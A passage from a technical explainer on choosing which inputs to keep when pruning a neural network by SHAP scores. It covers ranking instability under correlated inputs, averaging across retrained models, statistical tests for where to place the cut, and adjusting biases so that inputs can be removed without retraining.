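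The paper recommends a set of three nearly uncorrelated inputs, whose SHAP ranking matched its other analysis. However, the classifier had a lower AUC with these inputs (0.865) than with a set of seven correlated measurements (0.884). Combining inputs to decorrelate them also does little to reduce data collection, since someone still has to measure every quantity that goes into a combined input.

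In the study, SHAP correctly gave one input, the momentum concentration, a low rank, although that input reaches an AUC of 0.807 alone. Adding it to four other measurements left the AUC at 0.878, so the network didn't need it.

In *Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data*, Barr, Xu and colleagues (2020) generated data from a known formula with two inputs and trained a dense network with three hidden layers and 255 weights. They then added two redundant inputs, each a random linear combination of the original two, and two inputs of pure noise. The labels stayed the same, and only the network's input layer grew. Deep SHAP gave substantial credit to the redundant inputs, and adding the separate shares of credit back together did not recover the SHAP values from the original network. Barr and colleagues plot the mismatch but don't measure its size.

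A related test introduced a correlation between the two original inputs. The SHAP values shrank, but most of the change disappeared when the uncorrelated data was used as the background. The correlation had changed the average prediction that SHAP compares against, but had barely changed what the network learned.

### Why the order changes between training runs

When two inputs are identical, the random initial weights determine how the network splits credit between them. At each step, gradient descent changes a first-layer weight in proportion to the value of its input. The weights from the two inputs to a given hidden unit therefore change by the same amount, so the difference between them stays constant during training.

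Suppose one run starts with weights of 0.3 and −0.1 for *x*₁ and *x*₂, and fitting the data requires the two to add up to 1. Training ends at 0.7 and 0.3. Another run starts at −0.2 and 0.4 and ends at 0.2 and 0.8. If *x*₃ has a weight of 0.6 in both, the first network ranks the inputs *x*₁, *x*₃, *x*₂ and the second ranks them *x*₂, *x*₃, *x*₁, even though their predictions on real data are identical. Weight decay gradually evens out the two weights, and so their scores, but if the columns differ even slightly, other factors push the network toward one of them, and those can also vary from run to run.

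Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no method of ranking can avoid this problem entirely. They define three properties:

- A **faithful** ranking puts the inputs in the order of the trained network's own scores.
- A **stable** ranking is the same for every network that training could have produced.
- A **complete** ranking puts every pair of inputs in order, with no ties.

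No ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if, for any two inputs in a correlated group, training can produce one network that scores the first input higher and another that scores the second higher. A complete ranking must put one of the two above the other, say *x*₁ above *x*₂. If the ranking is stable, *x*₁ is above *x*₂ for every network. But some network gives *x*₂ the higher score, and a ranking faithful to that network must put *x*₂ above *x*₁.

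The assumption holds when two inputs are interchangeable. Swapping their weights in a trained network gives an equally accurate network with the two scores swapped. If training has no built-in preference for either input, it produces both orders equally often, so the order in any one network is due to chance.

Correlation between two inputs doesn't guarantee that retraining will reverse their order in the ranking. Caraker and colleagues tested boosted trees on 32,581 loans, where a borrower's age and length of credit history have a correlation of 0.86. Retraining never reversed their order, because age contributed about three times as much as credit history. In practice, the order reverses only when two inputs are strongly correlated and have similar scores.

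An ordinary SHAP ranking is faithful and complete, so it can't also be stable when inputs are correlated, and the order can change from one training run to the next. This matters more for scientists who publish the order as a finding about the world than for pruning, where two runs can drop different copies of the same signal and lose nothing, as long as each run keeps one.

### How often the order changes

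Caraker and colleagues trained 20 models with different random seeds on each of 77 public data sets and looked at pairs of inputs with a correlation above 0.5. In 52 of the data sets (68%), retraining reversed the ranking of at least one such pair in more than 10% of the models.

The 68% figure includes any data set with at least one unstable pair of inputs, even if both are at the bottom of the ranking, so it doesn't mean that 68% of rankings are useless. Data sets with more inputs have more pairs that could be unstable. The share was 35% among data sets with fewer than 20 inputs and 93% among the rest. All the models were XGBoost models.

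The neural network experiment used KernelSHAP to score the inputs of 20 MLPs. All 20 were trained on a single data set, which contains 30 measurements of cell nuclei for each of 569 breast tumour samples.

| Source of variation | Pairs with a flip rate above 10% | Average flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 MLPs trained with different seeds | 380 of 435 (87%) | 28% |
| One MLP, 20 background samples of 50 examples | 47 of 435 (11%) | 3% |
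| One MLP, 20 background samples of 200 examples | 18 of 435 (4%) | 2% |

The flip rate here is how often two inputs swap order in the ranking, with a maximum of 50%. The perimeter and area of the largest nuclei, whose correlation is 0.98, had a flip rate of 40% between networks but never flipped within one network. Most of the instability therefore came from training, not from KernelSHAP's sampling.

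XGBoost had far fewer unstable pairs on the same data, 162 of 435 (37%). Caraker and colleagues suggest this is because neural networks have more ways to reach the same accuracy. But the 87% for neural networks covers all pairs, whatever their correlation, so it measures the effect of retraining in general. It may also be too high, because each seed in the main experiments changed the split between training and test data as well. Fixing the test set for XGBoost cut its unstable pairs from 162 to 102.

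### Results that apply only to boosted trees

The impossibility proof covers any model that meets its assumption. Much of the rest of the work concerns boosted trees. Each tree corrects the errors left by the previous ones, so an input that happens to be chosen early keeps an advantage over inputs correlated with it. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) call this first-mover bias in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*. They found that it grew as they added trees to a single model.

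The formula derived from this mechanism for the ratio of the favoured input's score to the other input's is 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.95, it predicts a ratio of about 10. Measured ratios of how often XGBoost used each input were between 1.3 and 2.6, depending on tree depth, so the formula is only a rough approximation even for the models it describes.

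A neural network trains all its weights together, so no input gains an advantage by being used first. For networks, *The Attribution Impossibility* shows only that its theorem applies if training makes one input in each correlated group dominant, and it gives no formula for the ratio of the scores. The paper's quick test for unstable pairs counts how often trees split on each input, so it doesn't work on networks.

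### Four remedies on the same examples

The table compares the usual remedies on this section's examples by how much of the output's variance a retrained network can explain with the inputs each remedy keeps.

| Method | 0.5*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂ + 0.6*x*₃, keep one | 3*x*₁ − 2*x*₂ + 1.5*x*₃, keep two | Ten copies and five others, keep five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional SHAP | 26% | 31% | 10% |
| Group scores, one input kept per group | 74% | 100% | 98% |
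| Drop the lowest, retrain and re-rank | 74% | 31% | 90% |
| Average the scores of many networks | 26% | 31% | 10% |
| Average the signed values of many networks | 26% | 100% | 10% |
| Observational SHAP | 26% | 100% | 10% |

The averages assume that training favours each copy equally often. Group scores do best in all three cases, but the examples suit them because every group consists of exact copies.

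### Scoring correlated inputs as a group

If SHAP treats a correlated group as one player, the group's columns become known or unknown together. SHAP fills in unknown columns from the same background example, so it never runs the network on a row where two copies disagree. In the split-credit example, the pair scores 0.80 and *x*₃ scores 0.48, which is the right order. Grouping also reduces the number of subsets needed for an exact calculation, from about a billion to 32 for 30 inputs in five groups.

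Researchers who already have individual SHAP values can approximate a group score by adding the members' signed values on each example, then averaging the absolute values of the sums. The order matters: for 3*x*₁ − 2*x*₂, this method gives 0.80, while adding the two finished scores gives 3.99. The sum equals the true group score only if the members don't interact with inputs outside the group. It also includes the network's behaviour on rows where the copies disagree, so it may not undo a split between them in a real network.

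Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting a total for each group and describing its members as interchangeable. They did not test how well the groups work for selecting inputs. They group any two inputs with a correlation above 0.5, which is too loose to support their advice that a researcher may keep any member. If the outcome is the sum of two inputs with a correlation of 0.5, dropping either one leaves 25% of the outcome's variance unexplained. A threshold on pairwise correlations also misses some redundancy. The noisy sum *Z* has a correlation of exactly 0.5 with each of its ingredients, so this rule would leave it ungrouped.

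Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, tried a simpler version on loan data. They ranked the inputs of an XGBoost model by SHAP and took the top 25. They then dropped the lower-ranked input from each highly correlated pair, unless it was in the top ten, until 20 inputs remained. Compared with keeping the top 20, this raised the AUC from 0.6641 to 0.6658 for XGBoost, and from 0.6720 to 0.6725 for a model that adds up a separate curve for each input. These gains are too small to show much. The filter also can't help a group of correlated inputs that all rank below the top 25, which is the main danger when SHAP splits credit among them.

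### Dropping one input at a time

If a researcher drops only the lowest-ranked input, retrains the network and recomputes the scores, the remaining copies of a dropped input can take over its weight. In the split-credit example, the researcher drops one copy first. The retrained network gives the other copy a weight of 1, which doubles its score to 0.80, and *x*₃ becomes the lowest-ranked input.

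Re-ranking works less well with ten copies. The procedure first drops four copies, which raises the weight of each remaining copy to 1/6. Each now scores 0.13, just above the 0.12 of the independent inputs. The procedure then drops all five independent inputs and one more copy, leaving five copies of the same signal. These explain 90% of the variance, up from 10%, but four of the five are redundant. Re-ranking also can't fix cancelling weights, because the first cut relies on the original network's inflated scores.

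Removing inputs one at a time takes 20 rounds of training and scoring to go from 30 inputs to ten. Removing several per round takes fewer rounds, but a single round can then remove every copy of a signal.

Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025) also point out, in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, that removing the lowest-ranked inputs step by step does not help if irrelevant inputs start out near the top. They simulated an outcome equal to *X*₁ + *X*₂ plus noise, where *X*₁ and *X*₂ had a correlation of 0.5. Three other inputs had no effect on the outcome but had a correlation of 0.8 with *X*₁, *X*₂ and each other. In a random forest, which averages many separately grown decision trees, all three ranked above *X*₁ and *X*₂.

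Fröhlich and colleagues used the forest's own importance score, not SHAP, so a neural network might rank these inputs differently. The forest's ranking also reflects how well the irrelevant inputs predict the outcome. Any one of them alone explains 64% of the outcome's variance, while *X*₁ alone explains 56%. The three irrelevant inputs together explain 74%, and *X*₁ and *X*₂ together explain 75%. The ranking would seriously mislead someone looking for causes, but pruning by it would reduce accuracy very little on similar data.

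### Averaging over many trained models

Retraining changes the ranking at random, so averaging the scores of many models makes the ranking steadier. Caraker and colleagues propose DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP). In its full form, it trains 200 XGBoost models with randomly chosen settings and discards the less accurate ones. It then selects up to 30 of the rest that rely on different inputs and averages their SHAP values.

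In *First-Mover Bias*, Caraker and colleagues measured stability as the average rank correlation between the results of 50 repeated runs. On simulated data with ten groups of five inputs and a correlation of 0.9 within groups, the best single model scored 0.958. DASH scored 0.977, as did retraining 30 models with new seeds and averaging them, so DASH's selection step wasn't needed for stability there. It did cut the time from 234 seconds to 140, compared with 44 seconds for the usual single model. On the breast cancer data, DASH raised stability from 0.376 to 0.925, and plain retraining reached 0.862.

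The cost rises steeply when two scores are close. For a 5% chance of getting a pair in the wrong order, *The Attribution Impossibility* gives the number of models as

$$M\approx 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2},$$

where Δ is the average gap between the two scores and σ is how much that gap varies from one model to another. For the largest nuclei's perimeter and area in XGBoost, this comes to about 120 models. The measured flip rate was still 30% with 25 models. It fell to zero with 50, but Caraker and colleagues had trained only 50 models for this test, so the last average probably had nothing left to vary.

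Averaging over many runs makes a ranking more repeatable, but it doesn't make it right for pruning. In the split-credit example, the two copies would average a weight of 0.5 each, and *x*₃ would rank first every time. The average also describes what training tends to produce, so someone who plans to mask inputs in one particular network needs that network's own scores.

*First-Mover Bias* averages the signed SHAP values for each example across models, so weights of 3 and −2 in one model largely cancel against −2 and 3 in another. *The Attribution Impossibility* averages each model's final importance scores, which keeps the inflation from these opposing weights. Averaging the signed values is therefore safer for pruning.

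Neither paper tested DASH on neural networks, although its final step works with SHAP values from any model. Training 25 networks also takes nearly as much compute as the leave-one-out test from the previous section, which would take 30 additional training runs for 30 inputs.

### Observational SHAP

Observational SHAP splits the credit equally between exact copies, regardless of how the network weights them. Cancelling weights therefore can't inflate their scores, and the copies can't swap places between runs. But in the split-credit example, the copies again score 0.40 each, and *x*₃ still ranks first with 0.48.

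The order can still flip when inputs are nearly identical. Suppose two inputs have a correlation of 0.99 and the network gives them weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Their interventional scores are 0.56 and 0.24, and their observational scores are 0.405 and 0.399. A training run that ended with the weights swapped would reverse both orders, although the observational scores would barely change. Caraker and colleagues extend their theorem to observational SHAP for inputs with equal effects and equivalent causal positions. They acknowledge that their experiments on this question used the interventional mode of the SHAP software, so those experiments don't show how observational scores behave.

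The near-tie is still useful because it shows that the order of the two inputs means little. But observational scores are slow to compute, and comparing the inputs' correlations provides much of the same information with much less computation.

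## How certain is the ranking, and where should the cut fall?

A mean absolute SHAP score is an average over a sample of examples, so a different sample gives slightly different scores and sometimes a different order. Neuhof and Benjamini (2024), in *Confident Feature Ranking*, trained one XGBoost model on bicycle-hire data and ranked its seven inputs on 1,000 separate samples of 50 examples. The working-day input ranked fourth and the month fifth in 69.4% of the samples. In 29.1% they swapped places, so a researcher who kept the top four inputs would have kept the month instead of the working-day input. The model was the same each time, so this sampling error adds to the ranking changes between training seeds. Computing SHAP values for more examples reduces the sampling error.

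### Rules for placing the cut

SHAP ranks the inputs but doesn't determine how many to keep. Suppose ten inputs score 0.40, 0.25, 0.12, 0.08, 0.05, 0.04, 0.03, 0.015, 0.010 and 0.005, which add up to 1. Now suppose the data also contain 100 noise columns that the network has fitted slightly, each scoring 0.005, while the original ten scores stay the same. The table shows how many inputs some common rules keep.

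| Rule | Kept out of 10 | Kept out of 110 |
|---|---|---|
| Top five | 5 | 5 |
| Smallest set with 95% of the total score | 7 | 95 |
| Score of at least 0.01 | 9 | 9 |
| Score of at least twice the average | 2 | 7 |
| Stop at the largest drop (the "elbow") | 1 | 1 |

Keeping the top *k* makes sense if something outside the ranking fixes the number, such as a budget for measurements. Otherwise *k* is arbitrary.

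The share-of-total rule relies on the total score being worth preserving, but the total also includes fitted noise and weights that cancel. Here the rule keeps at least 85 noise columns. A fixed threshold relies on a score of 0.01 having a known meaning, yet the same network has different scores for its logit and its probability. A threshold relative to the average, like the one Rane and colleagues used for brain images, avoids the problem of units but depends on how many weak inputs the data contain. The elbow rule relies on the scores falling into two clear groups. They don't in this example, and the elbow moves from the first input to the second if the researcher uses the largest ratio between neighbouring scores instead of the largest difference.

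Another rule is to remove inputs from the bottom of the ranking, measure the error with each shorter list, and keep the shortest list whose error is within, say, 1% of the best. Unlike the other rules, this one is based on how well the network predicts. It needs validation data separate from the final test data. It also assumes that the best short list consists of the top-ranked inputs, and that the differences in error exceed the variation between training runs.

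### Two inputs at the cut

Suppose a researcher wants to keep 10 of 20 inputs and has computed SHAP values for 100 examples. Input A ranks tenth with a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.050, and input B ranks eleventh with 0.044. The standard deviation of the absolute SHAP values is 0.040 for A and 0.045 for B. Dividing these by √100 gives standard errors of 0.0040 and 0.0045, so the 95% intervals are 0.042 to 0.058 for A and 0.035 to 0.053 for B.

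The intervals for A and B overlap, but their scores may still differ. Both scores come from the same 100 examples, so they should be compared using the difference between A and B on each example. If the absolute SHAP values of A and B are uncorrelated across examples, the difference of 0.006 has a standard error of 0.0060. Two inputs with equal true scores would then produce a gap at least this large in A's favour about 16% of the time. If the correlation is 0.9, the standard error falls to 0.0020 and the probability to about 0.14%.

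Neuhof and Benjamini turn such comparisons into an interval for each input's rank. Here an input's "true" score is its average over unlimited examples for the same trained model. For every ordered pair of inputs, the null hypothesis is that the first input's true score is at least as high as the second's. The method has three steps:

1. Run a one-sided paired t-test for every ordered pair.
2. Correct for the number of tests with Holm's procedure, which demands the most of the smallest p-value and slightly less of each one after it.
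3. Count the inputs that score significantly higher than a given input, which gives its best possible rank, and those that score significantly lower, which gives its worst.

With 20 inputs there are 380 tests. Even if all the other 189 pairs differ clearly, Holm's procedure requires a p-value below about 0.026% to separate A from B at the 5% level. The p-value in the correlated case is 0.14%, so A and B both get the rank interval 10 to 11. Neuhof and Benjamini's rule for a top-*k* set keeps every input whose interval reaches the top *k*, so the researcher would keep 11 inputs. With 95% intervals, this set has at least a 95% chance of containing the whole true top ten.

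The calculation requires no retraining, only the table of SHAP values. In simulations with a 90% coverage target, the intervals covered the true ranks almost 100% of the time, so they are wider than necessary. The coverage guarantee can fail when the scores have an extremely long tail, as they might for an input that matters only to a few patients. Neuhof and Benjamini tested the method with SHAP only on tree models, but the calculation is the same for a network.

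The intervals describe one network's ranking, and even a certain ranking can be a bad guide to pruning. In the previous section's split-credit example, computing SHAP values for more data points would only make it more certain that *x*₃ ranks above the two copies.

### Comparing inputs with shuffled copies

Another approach estimates how high a useless input would score. Ekeany (2020), in *Boruta-Shap*, combines SHAP with an older method called Boruta. The software works in rounds:

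1. Copy every input and shuffle each copy, which breaks its link with the outcome. These copies are called shadows.
2. Train a model on the real inputs and the shadows together, and compute SHAP scores for all of them.
3. Give a "hit" to every real input that outscores the best shadow.
4. Test each input's record of hits, accept the inputs that win significantly often, and remove those that lose significantly often.
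5. Repeat with new shadows until every input has a verdict or the rounds run out.

The software's description mentions a t-test, but BlackArbsCEO's change notes for *borutashap modern*, a later version of the package, refer to a binomial test. Its null hypothesis is that an input beats the best shadow half of the time. After 20 rounds, an input would be accepted at the 5% level if it had beaten the best shadow at least 15 times and removed if it had done so at most 5 times, before any correction for testing many inputs.

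Requiring an input to score higher than the best shadow is a strict test. With 30 inputs, a pure noise column is interchangeable with the 30 shadows, so it scores higher than all of them in only about 1 round in 31. Weak but useful inputs may therefore fail too. ARFS, a related Python package, lets the user compare inputs with a lower percentile of the shadow scores, which keeps more weak inputs but also more useless ones.

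Shuffling also breaks a copy's links with the other inputs, so the comparison doesn't detect redundancy. Temperature in Celsius and temperature in Fahrenheit would both score higher than their shuffled copies. This fits Boruta's original purpose, which Kursa and Rudnicki (2025) describe in *Wrapper Algorithm for All Relevant Feature Selection* as finding all the relevant inputs, but a researcher who wants the shortest sufficient list needs another method.

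Every round requires training a new model with twice as many inputs, so a network would need perhaps dozens of training runs. It would also need a separate implementation, because Ekeany's software accepts only tree models. Ekeany reports that the method is faster than the original Boruta and selects better inputs, but gives no accuracy figures.

### Regressing the outcome on SHAP values

Kraev, Koseoglu and colleagues (2024), in *shap-select*, train only one model. They compute its SHAP values on a validation set and fit a linear regression (logistic for a yes/no outcome) that predicts the true outcome from those values. If the model were perfect, every coefficient would be 1, because the SHAP values would add up to the outcome apart from a constant.

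The null hypothesis for each input is that its coefficient is zero, so its SHAP values don't help to predict the outcome once the others are in the regression. The procedure removes the input with the weakest evidence against this hypothesis, refits the regression, and repeats. It keeps the inputs whose coefficients are positive and significant at the 5% level. A negative coefficient means the input pushes predictions in the wrong direction.

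Using the true outcome corrects a weakness of mean absolute SHAP. In the earlier example, the network learned *X* + 0.3*V* + 0.5*W* even though *W* was unrelated to the outcome, and the SHAP ranking put *V* last. The regression would give coefficients of about 1 for *X* and *V* and about 0 for *W*, so it would drop *W*.

Interactions can still make the regression remove an input that the network needs. Suppose *Y* = *x*₁*x*₂ + 0.6*z*, where the inputs are independent and equally likely to be 1 or −1. The SHAP values of *x*₁ and *x*₂ are both *x*₁*x*₂/2, so the regression treats one column as a duplicate and removes it. The remaining column predicts the product perfectly with a coefficient of 2, but a network retrained without the removed input couldn't predict the product at all.

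Kraev and colleagues tested the method with XGBoost on 284,807 card transactions, of which 492 were fraudulent. They retrained on the inputs that each method selected and measured the F1 score, which combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alarms that were correct.

| Method | Inputs kept | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 30 | 0.859 |
| Top 15 by mean absolute SHAP | 15 | 0.869 |
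| shap-select | 6 | 0.870 |
| Original Boruta | 11 | 0.881 |

The reduction to six inputs is impressive, but the differences in accuracy are tiny. The test set had about 57,000 transactions, and the reported accuracies correspond to 25 errors with all inputs, 23 with either SHAP method and 21 with Boruta. Differences this small, on one data set and one split, aren't enough to rank the methods.

### Testing a single prediction

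Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues (2022) ask in *SHAP-XRT* what a large SHAP value proves about a single prediction. If a patient's age, blood pressure, weight and height have SHAP values of 0.30, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.20, a doctor can't tell from the values alone which of these inputs to treat as important.

Their test concerns one example, one input *j* and one subset *C* of the other inputs. The null hypothesis is that knowing *j* as well as *C* leaves the distribution of the model's output unchanged. The test fixes *C* and *j* at their actual values, draws the remaining inputs from their distribution given the known ones, and records the output. It then draws *K* outputs with only *C* fixed. The p-value is

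$$p=\frac{1+\#\{\text{draws with an output at least as high}\}}{K+1}.$$

The test needs no retraining, but it needs a way to sample the unknown inputs given the known ones, a difficulty it shares with observational SHAP.

Teneggi and colleagues proved that, for outputs between 0 and 1 and large *K*, an input with SHAP value φ has an expected p-value of at most 2(1 − φ) under a test of the null hypothesis that the input has no effect, whichever other inputs are present. This bound is 5% or lower only when φ is at least 0.975, which requires one input to account for almost the whole prediction.

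One example is a network that looks for infected cells in blood images, with each quarter of the image treated as an input. When only one quarter contained an infected cell, its SHAP value was about 1 and the tests for all eight subsets rejected the null hypothesis. When two quarters contained infected cells, each had a SHAP value of about 0.5. Half of the tests for each of these quarters still rejected the null hypothesis, but the bound was 1 and therefore useless. So a clearly relevant input can have a modest SHAP value. The test also doesn't give a cutoff for a ranking averaged over many examples.

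### Limiting false discoveries in an LSTM

The false discovery rate is the expected share of selected inputs that are useless. In *CatNet*, Han, Chen and Fu try to keep this rate below a chosen level for an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence step by step and carries a memory forward. They extend the method of *Neural Gaussian Mirror for Controlled Feature Selection in Neural Networks* (2020), which measures importance without SHAP.

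The null hypothesis is that input *j* has no effect on the outcome. CatNet replaces the input with two mirrored copies, one with random noise added and one with the same noise subtracted. It scales the noise to make the copies as nearly independent as possible, trains the LSTM on them and computes their SHAP values. It then fits a smooth curve of each copy's SHAP values against the copy's own values and records the slope at every example. With *L*⁺ and *L*⁻ as the two lists of slopes, the statistic is

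$$M_j=\frac{\langle L^+,L^-\rangle}{\|L^+\|_2\,\|L^-\|_2}\,\max\bigl(\|L^+\|_1,\|L^-\|_1\bigr).$$

The fraction, which lies between −1 and 1, measures whether the slopes agree, and the other factor measures how large they are. The two copies of a useful input should have similar, large slopes, which makes *M* large and positive. For a useless input, *M* should be positive or negative equally often. The number of inputs with *M* below −*t* therefore estimates how many useless inputs have *M* above *t*. If 20 inputs lie above *t* and one lies below −*t*, the estimated false discovery rate is (1 + 1)/20, or 10%. CatNet picks the smallest *t* that brings this estimate down to the target.

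The full version trains one LSTM per input, and a faster version trains a single LSTM on the mirrored copies of all inputs. Han and colleagues tested the faster version on simulated data with 500 or 1,000 inputs and a target false discovery rate of 20%. The actual rate was between 3% and 10%, and the method found 73% to 93% of the relevant inputs. The relevant inputs were random walks and the useless ones were independent noise at each step, so they were easier to tell apart than they would be in most real data. Han and colleagues argue, but don't prove, that *M* is symmetric for useless inputs in an LSTM.

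For pruning, the share of relevant inputs found matters as much as the false discovery rate. Keeping an irrelevant input wastes a measurement, but the network can get worse if a relevant one is removed, and a target for the false discovery rate does not limit how many relevant inputs are missed.

### Choosing and testing on the same data

A researcher who ranks the inputs and then tests the top ones on the same data will find too many significant results, because the ranking favors inputs that happened to fit the noise. Suppose ten inputs are all useless and have independent p-values. Each has a 5% chance of a p-value below 0.05, but the one with the lowest p-value has a 40% chance. If the researcher keeps the two with the lowest p-values and tests one of them at random, the chance is 24%.

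Testing on fresh data avoids the bias but leaves less data for each step. Selective inference uses the same data for selection and testing, and corrects the p-value by comparing the result only with hypothetical data sets in which the procedure would have made the same selection. Suppose two inputs have test statistics that follow a standard normal distribution when the input is useless. Their absolute values are 2.1 and 1.5, and the researcher selects the input with the larger one. Its ordinary p-value is 0.036. But with the other statistic at 1.5, the researcher would have selected this input only if its own statistic exceeded 1.5 in absolute value, which happens with probability 0.134 if the input is useless. The corrected p-value is 0.036/0.134, or about 0.27.

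Shida, Shiraishi and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to a Shapley ranking in *Selective Inference for Shapley-Based Feature Selection in Nonlinear Regression Models*. Their score is closer to SAGE than to mean absolute SHAP. They measure how much adding an input to each subset of the other inputs reduces the training loss, which includes a penalty on large model weights, and average these reductions using the Shapley weights. They keep the *k* inputs with the highest scores. For each selected input, the null hypothesis is that adding it to a subset of the other selected inputs would never reduce this loss if the outcomes contained no noise.

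Shida and colleagues use a radial basis function network, which has one hidden layer of bell-shaped units. They fix these units in advance and fit only the output weights, so the scores and the cross-validation error that sets the penalty are all quadratic functions of the outcomes. To find the hypothetical data sets that lead to the same selection, they vary only the strength of the pattern under test and hold the rest of the outcome data fixed. Solving quadratic inequalities gives the exact range of strengths for which the same inputs and penalty are selected. They then compute the p-value from a chi distribution (the distribution of the length of a vector of normal variables) restricted to that range.

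They simulated ten useless inputs, kept the top two and tested one of those two, chosen at random, with 20 to 60 examples and 10,000 data sets per setting. At the 5% level, their test rejected the null hypothesis in 4.6% to 5.2% of cases, and the uncorrected test rejected it in 14% to 26%. A Bonferroni correction, which multiplied the p-value by 1,530 to cover every possible selection, almost never rejected it. Across eight real data sets, their test rejected more often than Bonferroni on all eight with 20 or 40 examples and on six with 60.

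The guarantee doesn't extend to a trained deep network, whose hidden layers also depend on the outcomes, so the scores are no longer quadratic. Shida and colleagues say the principle could cover such networks, but that it is often computationally difficult to work out which data sets lead to the same selection. Their exact result also requires independent Gaussian noise with a known variance, which real studies rarely have. Computing the score requires every subset of the inputs, and none of their experiments used more than 11.

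The test has three other limits that matter for pruning. The model that adds an input fits a separate curve for it but no interaction with the other inputs, so in the example *Y* = *x*₁*x*₂ + 0.6*z*, both *x*₁ and *x*₂ would get little credit. When two selected inputs are correlated, their tests can have the same null hypothesis, so the p-values can't show which of the two matters. The test covers only inputs that the ranking kept, so it provides no evidence that the dropped ones were useless.

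*Provable FDR Control for Deep Feature Selection* (Sawaya, 2026) proves approximate control of the false discovery rate for deep networks, including MLPs of any depth and networks with attention, but for a score that uses gradients instead of SHAP. The proof also assumes that certain rotations of the input data leave their distribution unchanged, which is unlikely to hold for a table of ages, blood pressures and yes/no columns.

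## Can inputs be removed without retraining the network?

A trained network still has weights for the inputs a researcher drops. Retraining solves this, but a rule that compares the errors of many shorter input lists would need a new network for each list. Adapting the existing network takes seconds. How well it then predicts depends on what replaces the missing values and how closely the dropped inputs are related to the others.

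### Deleting a column of weights

The first hidden layer of an MLP computes ReLU(*Wx* + *b*), where *W* has one column of weights for each input and *b* holds a constant bias for each hidden unit. Deleting an input's column from *W* removes the input and leaves the later layers as they are.

Deleting the column has the same effect as setting the input to 0 on every example. Zero is the input's average if the researcher standardised the data, but otherwise it can be far outside the input's usual range. Suppose a hidden unit computes

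$$\mathrm{ReLU}(0.02\,T+0.5\,a-5.8),$$

where *T* is a temperature in kelvin with an average of 290, and *a* is a standardised input. At the average temperature, the first term is 5.8 and cancels the bias, so the unit responds to *a*. Without the temperature column, the unit computes ReLU(0.5*a* − 5.8), which is 0 unless *a* is more than 11.6 standard deviations above its mean. Deleting one input has switched off the unit, so the network also loses the information that the unit carried about *a*.

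Adding the average contribution of the dropped inputs to the bias prevents this. If *D* is the set of dropped inputs and *μ*_D their averages, the new bias is

$$b'=b+W_D\,\mu_D.$$

In the example, the corrected bias is −5.8 + 0.02 × 290 = 0, so the unit computes ReLU(0.5*a). With this correction, deleting the columns gives the same result as replacing each dropped input with its average.

A network usually receives a categorical variable such as smoking status as one-hot columns for never, former and current, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the others. SHAP scores each column separately, so pruning by rank may remove only the "current" column. Current smokers then have 0 in both remaining columns, a state that never occurred in training. Removing the whole variable puts every patient in that state, which can be corrected by adding the variable's average contribution to the bias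 of each unit that received it. If half of the patients never smoked, 30% are former smokers and 20% are current smokers, and a unit's weights for the three columns are 1, 2 and −1, the correction adds 0.5 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.9 to its bias. No real patient is a mixture of the three categories, but the correction keeps the unit's average input the same.

### An average input does not give an average prediction

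Setting every input to its average gives the average output in a linear network, but may not in a nonlinear one. The one-unit network ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1) from the first section has an average output of 1/4, but its output is 0 when both inputs are at their average of 1/2.

Interventional SHAP averages the network's outputs over many filled-in values, whereas masking with the average runs the network once on an averaged input. An input can therefore have a SHAP score of zero and still change every prediction when someone masks it. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be independent and equally likely to be 1 or −1, and let the network compute

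$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2).$$

The last two terms add up to the absolute value of *x*₂, which is 1 on every example, so the output is always *x*₁ + 1 and the SHAP value of *x*₂ is always 0. But the average of *x*₂ is 0, a value that never occurs, and both terms are 0 there. Masking *x*₂ with its average therefore lowers every prediction by 1, while masking it with 1 or −1 changes nothing.

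For a yes/no column, the most common value may therefore be a safer replacement than the average, but using it shifts the average prediction if the column has a real effect. Averaging the outputs over several background values avoids both problems but requires several runs per prediction. A researcher can try all three on validation data without any training.

### Correlated inputs

When a network has split a signal between inputs, no fixed replacement value can make up for removing one of them. Suppose *f* = 0.5*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂, where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the two identical inputs from the split-credit example. Deleting *x*₂ halves every output, and the bias correction adds nothing because the mean of *x*₂ is 0. The mean squared error is 0.25, a quarter of the output's variance. Retraining raises the weight of *x*₁ to 1 and restores the original output.

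Deleting an input does more damage when large weights cancel. If the network computes 3*x*₁ − 2*x*₂ with the same identical inputs, deleting *x*₂ leaves 3*x*₁, which has a mean squared error of 4. Always predicting the average would give an error of 1.

*Lazy Estimation of Variable Importance for Large Neural Networks* (Gao, Stevens and colleagues, 2022) derives the general rule for linear models. If an input has coefficient β and variance σ², masking it with its average raises the mean squared error by β²σ². Retraining without it raises the error by only β²σ²(1 − *R*²), where *R*² is the share of the input's variance that the other inputs can predict. For example, if the coefficient is 0.5, the variance is 1 and the only other input has a correlation of 0.9 with this one, masking raises the error by 0.25 and retraining raises it by 0.0475.

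In a linear network, β²σ² is also the input's mean squared interventional SHAP value. SHAP therefore measures how much masking that one input would raise the loss, and it contains no information about *R*². Masking several correlated inputs together can raise the loss by more than the sum of the increases from masking each one alone. If ten identical unit-variance columns each have a weight of 0.1, masking one raises the loss by 0.01 and masking all ten raises it by 1.

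Gao and colleagues found the same gap between masking and retraining in a neural network that predicted winter rain and snow in the southwestern United States from ten ocean temperature indices. Several of the indices describe El Niño and are almost collinear, and masking greatly overstated the importance of two of them. In a second network with 220 ocean temperatures as inputs, masking greatly exaggerated the loss from removing even a small share of them.

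Masking inputs without retraining can overstate how much the network needs them, because a retrained network might recover the lost accuracy. Inputs that the network can lose without retraining are also unnecessary after retraining, as the first section explained.

### Seven data sets without retraining

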